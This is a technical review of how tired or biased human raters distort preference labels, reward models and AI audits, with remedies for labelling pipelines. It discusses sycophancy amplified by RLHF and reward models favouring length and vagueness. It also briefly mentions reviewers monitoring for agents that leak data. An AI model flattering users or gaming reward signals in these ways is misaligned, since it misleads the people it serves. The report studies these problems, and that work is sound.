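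Laboratory experiments on ego depletion use similar designs, so psychologists could combine their results and correct for publication bias. Glöckner cites one estimate of a medium-sized effect and another, with a more robust correction, between d = −0.10 and d = 0.25. A later replication in 23 laboratories found d = 0.04, which is within that range.

Studies of working professionals are harder to compare. Maier and colleagues screened 14,740 records for their review of health professionals, but summarised the results in words instead of calculating an average effect. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covered 23 articles, including 13 on healthcare, five on financial analysis and only two on courts, too few to reveal a gap in the literature.

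In a rough comparison, the larger studies found smaller effects. The drop was about 65 percentage points in 1,112 parole rulings and 6 points in 96,318 bail hearings. Antibiotic prescriptions rose during the morning in a study of 21,867 visits but not in one of 2 million. Publication bias would produce this pattern, but so would differences between the settings, and some of the larger studies also had better controls.

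Publication bias alone is unlikely to explain why 45% of the tests in Maier and colleagues' review were significant. If chance alone made 5 in 100 tests significant, that share would reach 45% only if journals published about 6 of the 95 null results. But if flexible analysis or uneven groups of patients had raised the false positive rate to 30%, journals could have published about half of the null results and the share would still have been 45%.

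### What a null result can miss

A null result is informative if the study could have detected an effect large enough to matter. The smallest effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 times its standard error. In the study of Swedish nurses, that is a d of about 0.075 for urgency ratings during overlapping shifts. In the bail study, it is about 3.5 points for the difference in releases just before and after lunch. Both studies could have detected effects much smaller than those that made decision fatigue famous.

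The studies could still have missed an effect if their participants were not very tired. The Swedish nurses took about 21 calls in a typical shift and averaged 4.8 minutes between calls, including time for paperwork. That may have been enough time to recover. However, the team also found no effect in its pilot data, when the nurses took about 25 calls a shift.

Fatigue may also be hard to detect in people who control their own pace. If mammogram readers stop when they feel tired, the data will contain few readings by tired people. The results support letting experts choose when to stop, but are weak evidence about people who have to meet a quota. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 22 airport baggage screeners who set their own pace. The screeners showed limited signs of declining vigilance when the flow of bags was low or medium, but their vigilance declined when the flow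 was high.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database but only four in real workplaces. Those four were the wartime radar report, the baggage study, the Norwegian mammogram study, and a study of 16 radar operators that found no decline.

Two real effects can also cancel each other out. Shroff and Vamvourellis give the example of a court where rude defendants appear more often at 3pm than at 5pm. If judges release fewer rude defendants but also become stricter as they tire, the release rate could stay the same all afternoon. Shroff and Vamvourellis think it unlikely that such influences would balance almost exactly in every session where they found no change.

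An average can also hide differences between people, if some become more cautious and others less. The Swedish team's test of personal defaults partly addresses this, because it can detect nurses moving towards their own defaults even when those defaults lie in different directions. But the main models assumed that fatigue affected every nurse equally. Each nurse contributed only about 34 calls on each side of the shift comparison, so the standard error for a single nurse's change was about 0.24 standard deviations, larger than the average effect the study was designed to detect. Shroff and Vamvourellis had a similar problem when they analysed the nine busiest judges separately. Most showed either a flat release rate or a trend too uncertain to interpret.

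Easy cases can dilute an effect in the same way. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* argues that irrelevant factors have more influence when a judge has only weak preferences about the relevant ones. Suppose a late hearing lowers the chance of a yes by 20 points in borderline cases, which are a tenth of the total, and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is then 2 points, so a study of all cases needs about 9,800 in each group. If the researchers can identify the borderline cases in advance, they need only 98 in each group.

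## How rater influences pass into a trained model

No published study appears to have measured how fatigue or queue position changes the preference labels that developers use for training. Researchers can still work out how a given labelling error would affect a model, and several teams have added errors on purpose to test this. The effect depends largely on whether the errors are random or favour a particular kind of response.

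### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response has a reward, and the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

chance of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−gap))

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. Training runs the formula in reverse and infers the gap from the share of raters, *p*, who prefer A:

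gap = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

If 75% of raters prefer A, the gap is ln(3), or 1.10.

### Random errors

Suppose that raters accidentally pick the wrong response in a share *e* of labels, whatever the responses are like. A response that should win with probability *p* then wins with probability:

observed preference = *e* + (1 − 2*e*) × *p*

With *p* = 0.75 and *e* = 0.1, the observed preference is 0.70, and the fitted gap shrinks from 1.10 to 0.85. The better response still has the higher reward as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. The gap shrinks most when the choice is clear. It shrinks by 38% for a response that should win 95% of the time, compared with 23% when *p* = 0.75, while a pair that should split evenly is unaffected.

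More labels can make up for random errors. In the example, errors cut the better response's lead over an even split from 25 points to 20, so a developer needs about 1.6 times as many labels to detect it. This multiple is roughly 1 ÷ (1 − 2*e*)², where *e* is the share of labels that are wrong, and it rises to about six when 30% are wrong.

Raters' real errors are unlikely to be spread evenly across comparisons. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, are noisy. If raters had made those errors at random, even an obviously better response would win only 61% of the time. The same paper says that disagreement is more common on complex or ambiguous prompts. Random errors do less damage there, because when two responses are close in quality, there is only a small difference for the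 errors to hide.

### Errors that favour one kind of response

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider rater errors in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that all go in the same direction. They suggest that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort. If a fraction *f* of labels come from raters in this state, and the state raises the chance of choosing the comforting response by *d*, the average preference shifts by *f* × *d*. With a fifth of the labels affected and a rise of 15 percentage points, the shift is 3 points, however many labels are collected.

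The same arithmetic applies to any irrelevant influence that favours a feature of the response. Tired raters who choose at random add random errors, but those who pick the longer answer because length is easy to judge shift the average towards long answers.

Shuffling the order would help students with late surnames, but if tired raters favour long answers, they will do so in whichever pairs come late, and the preference for length will remain in the data. A habit of choosing the left-hand answer, by contrast, roughly cancels out if the software randomises the sides.

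### How training enlarges a small shift

A shift from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the reward gap. What this does to the AI system depends on a penalty that developers include in training. If they trained only for high reward, the system could drift towards strange text that happens to score well. They therefore look for the system with the highest value of:

average reward − λ × distance from the starting model

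The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities for its responses have moved from the old model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the ideal solution, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward ÷ λ). An extra 0.12 of reward therefore multiplies the odds of the favoured response by exp(0.12 ÷ λ).

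At λ = 0.1, this ratio is about 3.3, so two responses that were equally likely before training would end up at 77% and 23%. A 3-point shift among raters would therefore become a 27-point shift in the model.

This result assumes perfect optimisation, and real training stops well short of that when λ is small. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) used a λ of 0.01. At that value, the formula would multiply the odds by more than 160,000.

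Training also enlarges real differences in quality in the same way. If one response is better by 1.10, a bias of 0.12 against it hardly matters. The bias has the most effect on features that both good and bad answers can have, such as a warm opening sentence, because a system can add one without making the rest of the answer worse.

### The effective number of raters

Raters who share a vendor, a schedule and the same distressing material may make similar errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the usual correction for clustered data to such raters. If each cluster has 200 raters and the correlation within it is 0.1, the correction divides the number of raters by 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9. A workforce of 1,000 in five clusters then counts as about 48 independent raters. Hiring more people into the same clusters could not raise that above 50, because each cluster can count as at most ten (1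 ÷ 0.1).

This loss of precision is separate from the shift in the average. If each rater gives one label, the standard error of a preference near 50% rises from 1.6 points with 1,000 independent raters to 7.2 with 48. The 3-point shift stays the same size but becomes much harder to detect, because it falls from almost two standard errors to less than half of one.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, as nobody has measured it for people who rate AI responses under shared working conditions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes by having nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39 on the main dataset, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same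 individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Kohli puts the effective number of human annotators at 4.0 to 5.8, depending on the dataset.

Ignoring shared errors can change a conclusion. In one example from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges cast 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of responses. Treating the votes as independent gave a significant result (z = 2.03), but treating each pair as one observation did not (z = 1.52).

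### Predictions of the rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis. They measured no effect of strain on preference labels, and they chose the values of *f*, *d* and the correlation for illustration. Most of the evidence that this kind of work causes strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and it is unclear how often people who compare AI responses work under similar conditions. The paper makes five testable predictions:

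1. The more distressing content raters have seen, the more they prefer responses that validate the user unconditionally.
2. Models trained on the affected labels show this style most with prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least with neutral questions.
3. Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
4. When a user is distressed, affected models offer more validation relative to advice or referrals.
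5. On borderline prompts, such as those expressing suicidal thoughts, affected models more often offer support instead of a standard refusal.

Only the first prediction concerns the raters directly, and testing it requires company records of what each rater saw and chose. The others concern model outputs, which could have the predicted pattern for other reasons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk compare their hypothesis with a simple alternative in which training makes a model equally warm on every topic. But warmth would also differ between topics if a company deliberately trained its model to comfort grieving users and answer factual questions plainly.

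Their planned pilot study would not settle the question either. It compares three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, to check whether the proposed measures of style work. Tulu was trained on preference ratings from another AI model, GPT-4o, so a difference between the versions would be little evidence of how tired or distressed human raters affect a model.

### Experiments with random errors

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on 19,852 comparisons after flipping some of the labels at random. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the same equations as above but doesn't train a separate reward model. Another model then compared the outputs with those of a model trained on the original labels. The model trained on flipped labels would have a win rate of 50% if the two were equally good. Its win rate was 45.9% with 10% of the labels flipped, 41.7% with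 20% and 34.5% with 30%.

Random errors therefore do harm, even though in theory the better response would still get the higher reward if labels were unlimited. When each comparison has only one label, there are no others to outweigh a wrong one, and DPO treats it as correct. Luo and colleagues also tested their method, which gives less weight to labels that conflict strongly with the model's predictions, and its win rate stayed between 53% and 55% at all three error rates. The method depends on wrong labels standing out from the rest, which they don't do when they reflect a widely shared bias.

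*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested two kinds of error in labels that run from −3 (the first response is much worse) to +3 (much better). One replaced labels with a random value. The other moved them one level up or down. The table shows how often the resulting reward model picked the better response on RewardBench, a standard test where guessing gets about 50%:

| Labels changed | Random replacement | Moved by one level |
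|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 84.6% |

The reward model still did fairly well when half of its labels were random. Random labels often match the original preference, so replacing half of the labels reverses only about a fifth of the preferences (3 in 7 of those replaced).

The paper calls the second kind of error "systematic" and concludes that its method is robust to systematic bias, but the result does not show what would happen if raters shared a bias. Each label was equally likely to move up or down, so the errors had no overall direction. They also never reversed a preference, since one step from +1 leads only to 0 or +2.

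### Experiments with shared biases

Luo and colleagues compared random and directional errors in a simulation where the true preferences were known. A simulated rater weighed several features of each response, and DPO estimated those weights from the rater's labels. With correct labels, the estimated weights pointed about 9 degrees away from the true ones. Flipping labels at random increased the error to 22 degrees. When the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, the error was 34 degrees, and their own method reduced it only to 32.

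In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) planted a shared bias in the training data of language models. They ended each response with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race, and simulated 60 annotators who on average favoured women's names and names common among Black Americans. The models chose each group of names about half the time before training, and chose the favoured groups 96% to 99% of the time after DPO.

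The annotators disagreed about race. When two responses differed only in the signed name, annotators preferred the name common among Black Americans about 67% of the time, yet the smaller of the two models came to use such names 99% of the time. The penalty formula predicts this amplification, and nothing counteracted it because a signature does not affect the quality of an answer.

The annotators' individual departures from the average had almost no effect on the model. Ferrara and colleagues removed 81% to 95% of the change by correcting for the shared bias alone, and correcting for each annotator separately worked about equally well. A model has no information about who will judge its response, so it can learn only what annotators have in common.

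They also proved that comparing annotators' labels can show who favours a feature more than the others do, but not whether a preference they all share is a bias or a response to real quality. So high agreement between raters is no evidence that they are free of a shared influence.

The planted bias was large enough on its own to turn an even choice into roughly 73% against 27%, a shift of 23 points, compared with 3 in the rater-state example. The experiment shows that training can enlarge a strong shared bias, but a weak one might have less effect than the formula implies.

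Training on labels from real people had mixed results. In a dataset of 30,847 judgments, 227 annotators preferred much longer answers about 73% of the time, and preferred answers with formatting, such as headings and bullet points, about as often. DPO made one model's answers 96 tokens (word fragments) longer and another's 68 tokens longer, but had no clear effect on how often either model used formatting. Equally strong preferences in the labels can therefore have very different effects on a model. Some of the longer answers were probably better, so the preference for length was not entirely a bias.

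Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, may also result from shared bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that ideal training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the starting model's responses that show it have a higher average exp(reward ÷ λ) than those that don't. They then gave public reward models questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, the reward models scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average score for about 30% to 40% of the questions.

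As the number of responses grew, picking the highest-scoring one produced more agreement on those questions and less on the others. The reward gap thus predicted whether agreement would rise or fall, but the experiment did not examine the labels used to train the reward models, so it can't show that raters caused the gap.

Reward models can also acquire preferences that people don't share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that features such as length, jargon and vagueness correlated on average at +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models but at −0.12 with human choices. A developer who finds a bias in a model therefore can't assume that the raters shared it.

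### The same errors in an audit

Auditors use human judgments to estimate how often an AI system fails. If reviewers give numerical scores, random errors average out and only make the estimate less precise. A yes-or-no verdict is more complicated, because reviewers can miss failures and can also flag good responses. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relationship, which in plain terms is:

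reported failure rate = share of failures caught × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that false alarms dominate when failures are rare. If 1% of responses are failures, and reviewers catch 90% of them but wrongly flag 2% of the rest, they will report a failure rate of nearly 3%.

An auditor who knows the reviewers' error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

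true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate)

The correction makes the estimate less precise. Suppose that 5% of a system's responses are failures and that reviewers catch 84% of them, with false alarms on 16% of the rest, like the reviewer in the morning example at the start of the report. For an audit of 1,000 responses, the standard error is 1.8 points after correction, compared with 0.7 points for reviewers who make no mistakes. If tiredness makes the reviewers worse at telling failures from good responses, so that they catch 69% of failures and raise false alarms on 31% of good responses, the standard error grows to 3.9 points. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when a judge separates good from bad poorly, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

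A shared influence does a different kind of damage. If the auditor measures error rates in the morning and the reviewers all change by the afternoon, the correction uses the wrong numbers:

| Reviewers | Failures caught | False alarms | Reported failure rate | Rate after correction with morning figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 84% | 16% | 19.4% | 5% |
| Afternoon, higher threshold | 69% | 7% | 10.1% | −9% |
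| Afternoon, poorer discrimination | 69% | 31% | 32.9% | 25% |

The true rate is 5% in every row. A larger audit would narrow the margin of error around −9% or 25%, but it wouldn't bring either estimate closer to 5%. An auditor could recognize −9% as an error because a rate can't be negative, but might believe the 25%.

Auditors who use an AI judge still need accurate human labels to measure the judge's error rates. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with a direct audit, which labels a simple random sample of a model's answers, on a multiple-choice test with known answers. With 200 correct labels, the direct audit typically came within about 2.5 points of the model's true accuracy. Using an AI judge required fewer labels than the direct audit in only 6 of 56 pairings of judge and model, even under favourable assumptions.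 The labels came from the test's answer key, so they contained none of the errors that human reviewers would make. In an ordinary audit, a bias shared by the human reviewers would distort the judge's measured error rates, and using those rates to correct the judge's results would carry the bias into the estimated failure rate.

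## What labelling and audit pipelines can change

Collecting more labels averages out the errors that differ between raters, but not the ones they share. Some of the cheapest measures therefore rearrange the work so that an irrelevant influence affects different items for different raters. Others show how large the errors are without directly reducing them.

### Random and reversed order

Suppose that two AI responses both deserve 60 points, but raters give 6 points less to anything they see late in a session. If every rater sees response A early and response B late, A averages 60 and B averages 54, however many raters there are. If the software instead draws a separate order for each rater, each response is the late one about half the time, and both average about 57. Luck will still favour one of them, but the typical gap shrinks with the square root of the number of raters:

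| Raters | Gap with one shared order | Typical gap with separate random orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 points | 6 points |
| 9 | 6 points | 2 points |
| 36 | 6 points | 1 point |

Randomizing the order turns a bias against B into noise, which averaging reduces. If each item gets only one label, the averaging happens across the many similar items that a reward model learns from.

If an irrelevant influence lowers two responses' scores by 3 points each, the comparison between them is unaffected, but an audit that reports what share of responses fail can be wrong. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes a study in which two annotators marked wording they found annoying in research papers. One annotator marked 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. Randomizing the order of the items spread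 the change evenly across the groups being compared, but the overall rate still depended on the day.

Mathur and colleagues recommend a separate random order for each worker. They point out that with a shared order, someone could lower a translation system's score by always placing its output after bad translations. Shuffling takes almost no effort, but it can make raters look less reliable. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* suggests that its annotators disagreed partly because each had seen different texts beforehand. A manager who judges a project by agreement between raters might prefer a shared order, which increases agreement by leading raters to make the same errors.

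In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019), workers rating emotion in speech agreed slightly more when they heard the clips in random order than when they heard them in context. But the surrounding items are sometimes relevant. A sarcastic reply may be impossible to judge without the previous turn, so it makes more sense to shuffle whole conversations than single turns.

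With only two raters, random order will often put an item late for both. Having them work in opposite orders prevents this. If scores drift steadily, every item's two positions average out to the middle of the list, and the unfairness disappears. If the drift is uneven, some unfairness remains. For example, if scores fall by 6 points only in the last quarter, items in the first and last quarters lose 3 points on average and the rest lose nothing. The CO-OPS mammogram trial found no clear benefit from reversing the order, but the readers' detection of cancer had barely changed along the list, so there was little to correct.

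### Logs and repeated items

Nobody can look for drift without a log of each rater's ID, queue position, start time and breaks, though the log doesn't correct drift by itself. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that preference datasets usually leave out time on task, breaks and workload. They would count drift in preferences over a session as evidence for their rater-state hypothesis if it remained after adjusting for topic, model version and changes to the instructions. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) offers a statistical model that estimates how much the strength of the previous case changes each rater's severity, which requires a record of the order in which raters judged the cases. Such logs cost little to store. The main drawback is the loss of privacy for workers, and managers could use a record of every pause to push people to work faster.

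Having labellers repeat some items measures their occasion noise. *Consistency is Key* (2023) had 16 crowd workers label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. A worker's two labels for a text matched 74% of the time, while labels from two different workers matched 67% of the time. The texts were chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, so self-agreement on ordinary data is probably higher. The paper also describes a search of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, which found only 56 that reported self-agreement. Most of those 56 studies repeated items within the same session, which can inflate the agreement.

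Raters in other projects have been more consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale and saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the two responses swapped. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average.

Repeating 5% of the items adds about 5% to the cost of labelling, but the number of repeats matters more than the percentage. With 100 repeats and 75% self-agreement, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. Rare labels need many more repeats. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), raters judged 90 descriptions of video clips twice, using 24 categories of error. Only eight categories came up often enough to analyse in Italian, and only two in German.

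Having raters judge the same item twice also can't reveal an error that a rater makes both times. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when others take it to mean "emotionally supportive". This rater would look perfectly consistent.

### Items with known answers

Planted items can show whether a rater is paying attention. The translation batches that Mathur and colleagues studied each contained 70 ordinary translations, 10 repeats, 10 deliberately damaged translations and 10 by human experts, so checks made up 30% of each batch. The checks also helped detect order effects, because the workers who failed them were those whose scores depended most on the previous score.

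Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a comparison planted to check annotators should look like an ordinary one and have an answer that is certain. In their experiments, such questions revealed more about annotators' effort than the usual attention checks, which instruct people to pick a particular answer. But for many preference labels there is no correct answer, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out. Questions whose answers are certain are also poor at detecting irrelevant influences, because these mostly affect close calls. Baseball umpires' previous calls, for instance, hardly affected their judgment of obvious pitches. A rater could therefore pass every check and still be swayed by the order of the difficult comparisons.

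In audits where misbehaviour is rare, planted cases could also keep reviewers alert. Many airports already add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether planted targets could replace a second reader. Volunteers searched images, 4% of which contained a simulated tumour or a target letter. Either two people checked each image, or one person checked it with enough planted targets mixed in to raise the share of images with a target to 44%. Volunteers who saw planted targets found more of the targets that had not been planted but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with targets from those without (d′) did not convincingly improve.

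The planted targets therefore mainly lowered the decision threshold. This could still be worthwhile in an audit if missing a dangerous action is much worse than a false alarm. Chen and Howe also describe two studies, of cervical-cancer and baggage screeners, in which short bursts of frequent targets also improved screeners' ability to tell targets from non-targets, but the effect fades within a few dozen images. The planted targets also have to resemble the real ones. Frequently showing people water bottles did not help them find rare guns. Similarly, planting commands that delete files may do little to help reviewers notice an agent leaking data.

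### More raters and clearer rubrics

Averaging the judgments of nine raters cuts random error to a third of one rater's, at nine times the cost, provided that they judge independently. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used the CO-OPS data to compare second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who could not. For women at their first screening whom the first reader wanted to recall, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time when the decision was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. Where it was hidden, a larger share of the women recalled had cancer (22.1% compared with 20.6%). But the first readers there also recalled fewer women. Hiding their decisions from the second reader could not have caused that, so the centres probably differed in other ways.

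Hiding earlier verdicts has little downside beyond a few more disagreements to settle, which rose from 3.37% to 3.57% of cases. The same precaution makes sense when people check an AI grader's work.

Clearer rubrics are meant to reduce differences between raters, but high agreement is weak evidence that they work. For *HateDay* (2024), annotators followed strict, detailed guidelines on hate speech, and all three agreed on 93.4% of tweets. But most tweets in a random sample are harmless, and if each annotator had flagged 3% of the tweets at random, all three would still have agreed on 91%.

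A rubric can also correct scores that are too high or too low overall without helping raters tell good responses from bad ones. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), adding example essays with marks reduced the average error of a panel of AI graders on 55 physics essays from about 13 marks to 3. But their ranking of the essays was still almost unrelated to the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.03. Developers should therefore check whether a new rubric improves how raters rank responses, as well as whether it brings their averages together.

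### Breaks and session limits

The evidence that compulsory breaks improve accuracy is weak. Neither bail judges nor Swedish nurses clearly changed their decisions after a break, and mammogram readers' extra recalls did not clearly find more cancers. Crowd workers who scored translations relied most on the previous score at the start of a batch, so splitting the work into more sessions could increase that reliance. The best evidence for limiting workload is that Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, though the early and late groups of testers may have differed.

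A paid ten-minute break every hour reduces the number of labels per paid hour by about 17%. Raters who read distressing material may need breaks for their own well-being, whatever the effect on their labels.

Even if a break changed people's ratings, most labelling projects couldn't tell whether it improved them. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) describes a new annotator who found stigma in 66.7% of items, while two experienced colleagues found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer may have needed less evidence to call something stigma, or may have noticed stigma that the others missed. Agreement with the majority can't settle this, because the majority may be wrong. Unlike the mammogram researchers, these projects have no later diagnosis to show whether a rater who flags more items is also more accurate.

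### An experiment for AI feedback

To test whether long sessions harm preference labels, researchers could pay raters to compare AI responses in a single four-hour session and in four one-hour sessions on different days. Every rater would complete both schedules, in random order and at least two weeks apart. If a comparison takes a minute, each rater would make 240 comparisons per schedule.

The main test would be accuracy on comparisons 61 to 240. By that point, raters have had equal practice under both schedules, but under the long one they have worked for more than an hour without a break. The software would randomise the order of the comparisons for each rater and which response appears on the left.

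Of these 180 comparisons, 50 would have an objective answer, such as the solution to a maths problem. The correct response would be longer in half of those and shorter in the other half. If tired raters guess more, their accuracy should fall on both kinds, but if they favour longer responses, it should fall only when the correct response is shorter. Researchers would also repeat about 24 comparisons from the first schedule in the second to measure occasion noise.

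By the usual power calculation, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9,800 judgments per schedule, or 196 raters with 50 each. Some people probably tire more than others, however. If the effect of long sessions varies between raters with a standard deviation of 5 points, the number needed rises to:

raters = (0.05² + 0.5 ÷ 50) × 2.8² ÷ 0.02² = 245

They would work 1,960 hours in total, which would cost about $29,000 at the $15 an hour that the PluriHarms raters earned. This sample would be large enough to detect a difference between the two kinds of objective comparison only if the difference were at least about 4 points.

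The researchers should publish their analysis plan before collecting data, including how they will treat raters who leave early. If tired raters can quit and are then left out of the results, their absence could hide the effect. The researchers should also have experts check the objective answers. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) estimated that only 86% of the items in a benchmark of research proposals with planted flaws were valid.

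Each schedule would also produce about 44,000 labels from comparisons 61 to 240. Researchers could train one reward model on each set and test whether the models score responses differently. The experiment would not cover distressing content or months of full-time labelling.

### AI graders

The order of items can affect AI models' judgments as well as people's. When models choose between two responses, many favour one position. Ebadian and colleagues asked models which of two research proposals was sounder, once in each order. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 66% of the time but right in both orders for only 43% of pairs, so its choice depended on the order for about 46% of them. For Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, the strongest models tested, the choice depended on the order for a little under 20% of pairs. These rates are higher than they would be on ordinary pairs, because the researchers had removed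 items that were easy for some models.

The size and direction of position bias vary between models. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly preferred the second summary, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no preference. GPT-4o-mini also leaned towards the second summary in that study, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* it favoured the first response on 72% of questions. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), where judges ranked five responses, a response's chance of being ranked first varied only from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position.

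Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal whether the order biases the verdict. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) had an AI judge compare videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. Its verdicts agreed 83–87% of the time across repeated runs in the same order. But the human editors won 55.6% of comparisons when their video came first and 20.2% when it came second.

Earlier items can also affect an AI grader if they are in the same prompt or conversation. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had small open models grade items in batches of 25. Shuffling the items into new batches changed 11–22% of decisions about harmful comments and short exam answers, although overall accuracy was almost the same as when models graded each item alone. For somewhat larger models, 6–15% of decisions changed. A majority vote over nine orders of the same batch still left more than half of the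 changes, partly because each item was still graded alongside the same other items.

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, in conversations where most earlier verdicts were the same. The earlier verdicts shifted the next one by about 5 percentage points on average, and by more when the model was unsure. Temkit describes the shift as towards the earlier verdicts, but the average is negative, which by the paper's own formula would mean a shift away from them. Fifty earlier verdicts had no more effect than five, so the effect did not build up as fatigue would.

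Order effects are easier to remove in AI graders than in human ones, because an AI grader can start each item with no memory of the last. Xie and Alanwar recommend giving each ambiguous item its own prompt and storing the processed instructions for reuse, which avoids most of the extra cost. When the grader compares two items, developers can ask in both orders and count contradictory answers as a tie, though this doubles the cost.

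A more serious objection to AI graders is that one model applies the same errors to every item. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets. Repeated runs agreed closely with each other (a median kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less with the human majority (0.54). GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%, so a developer who uses only one model applies its threshold to the whole dataset.

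Labelling more tweets would not remove the error that comes from the choice of model and task design. For offensive language, that choice made the variance of the estimated rate 77 times as large as sampling alone would, so the 3,000 tweets were about as informative as 39 would be if sampling were the only source of error. Human raters' rates varied about half as much between versions of the task as AI models' rates did. Using several models helps less than it seems to, because they often make the same mistakes, as Kohli found with nine AI judges.

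AI graders can be the better choice for some tasks. Anthropic's automated check, for example, stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than its human testers did. Preferences and borderline harm often have no answer key, so people who haven't seen the AI's verdict still need to label a random sample.

### Keeping disagreement in the data

Replacing several ratings with a majority label makes a 6–4 split look the same as a unanimous vote. Keeping every rater's label takes little effort and lets a reward model learn that the 6–4 vote was close. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Davani and colleagues in which models that preserved each annotator's perspective could outperform models trained on the majority vote on subjective tasks.

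Disagreement isn't always worth preserving, though. Suppose 60% of ratings favour response A over response B. Perhaps 60% of people always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. A developer might then give the two groups different responses, or decide openly whose preference should prevail. Or perhaps everyone is unsure and picks A six times in ten. The responses are then close to a tie, and there are no separate groups to serve.

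A 60–40 split between two labels can arise because annotators hold stable but different views, or because each annotator's answer varies, with a 60% chance of one label each time. Having the same people label the same items twice can distinguish these cases. In the first, people give the same answer both times. In the second, they do so only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Real data will usually be a mixture. *Consistency is Key* proposes sorting items this way, treating stable disagreement as a sign of differing perspectives and unstable disagreement as a sign of ambiguity or poor labelling. In its own test, however, these categories did not match two researchers' judgments of which items were subjective and which were ambiguous.
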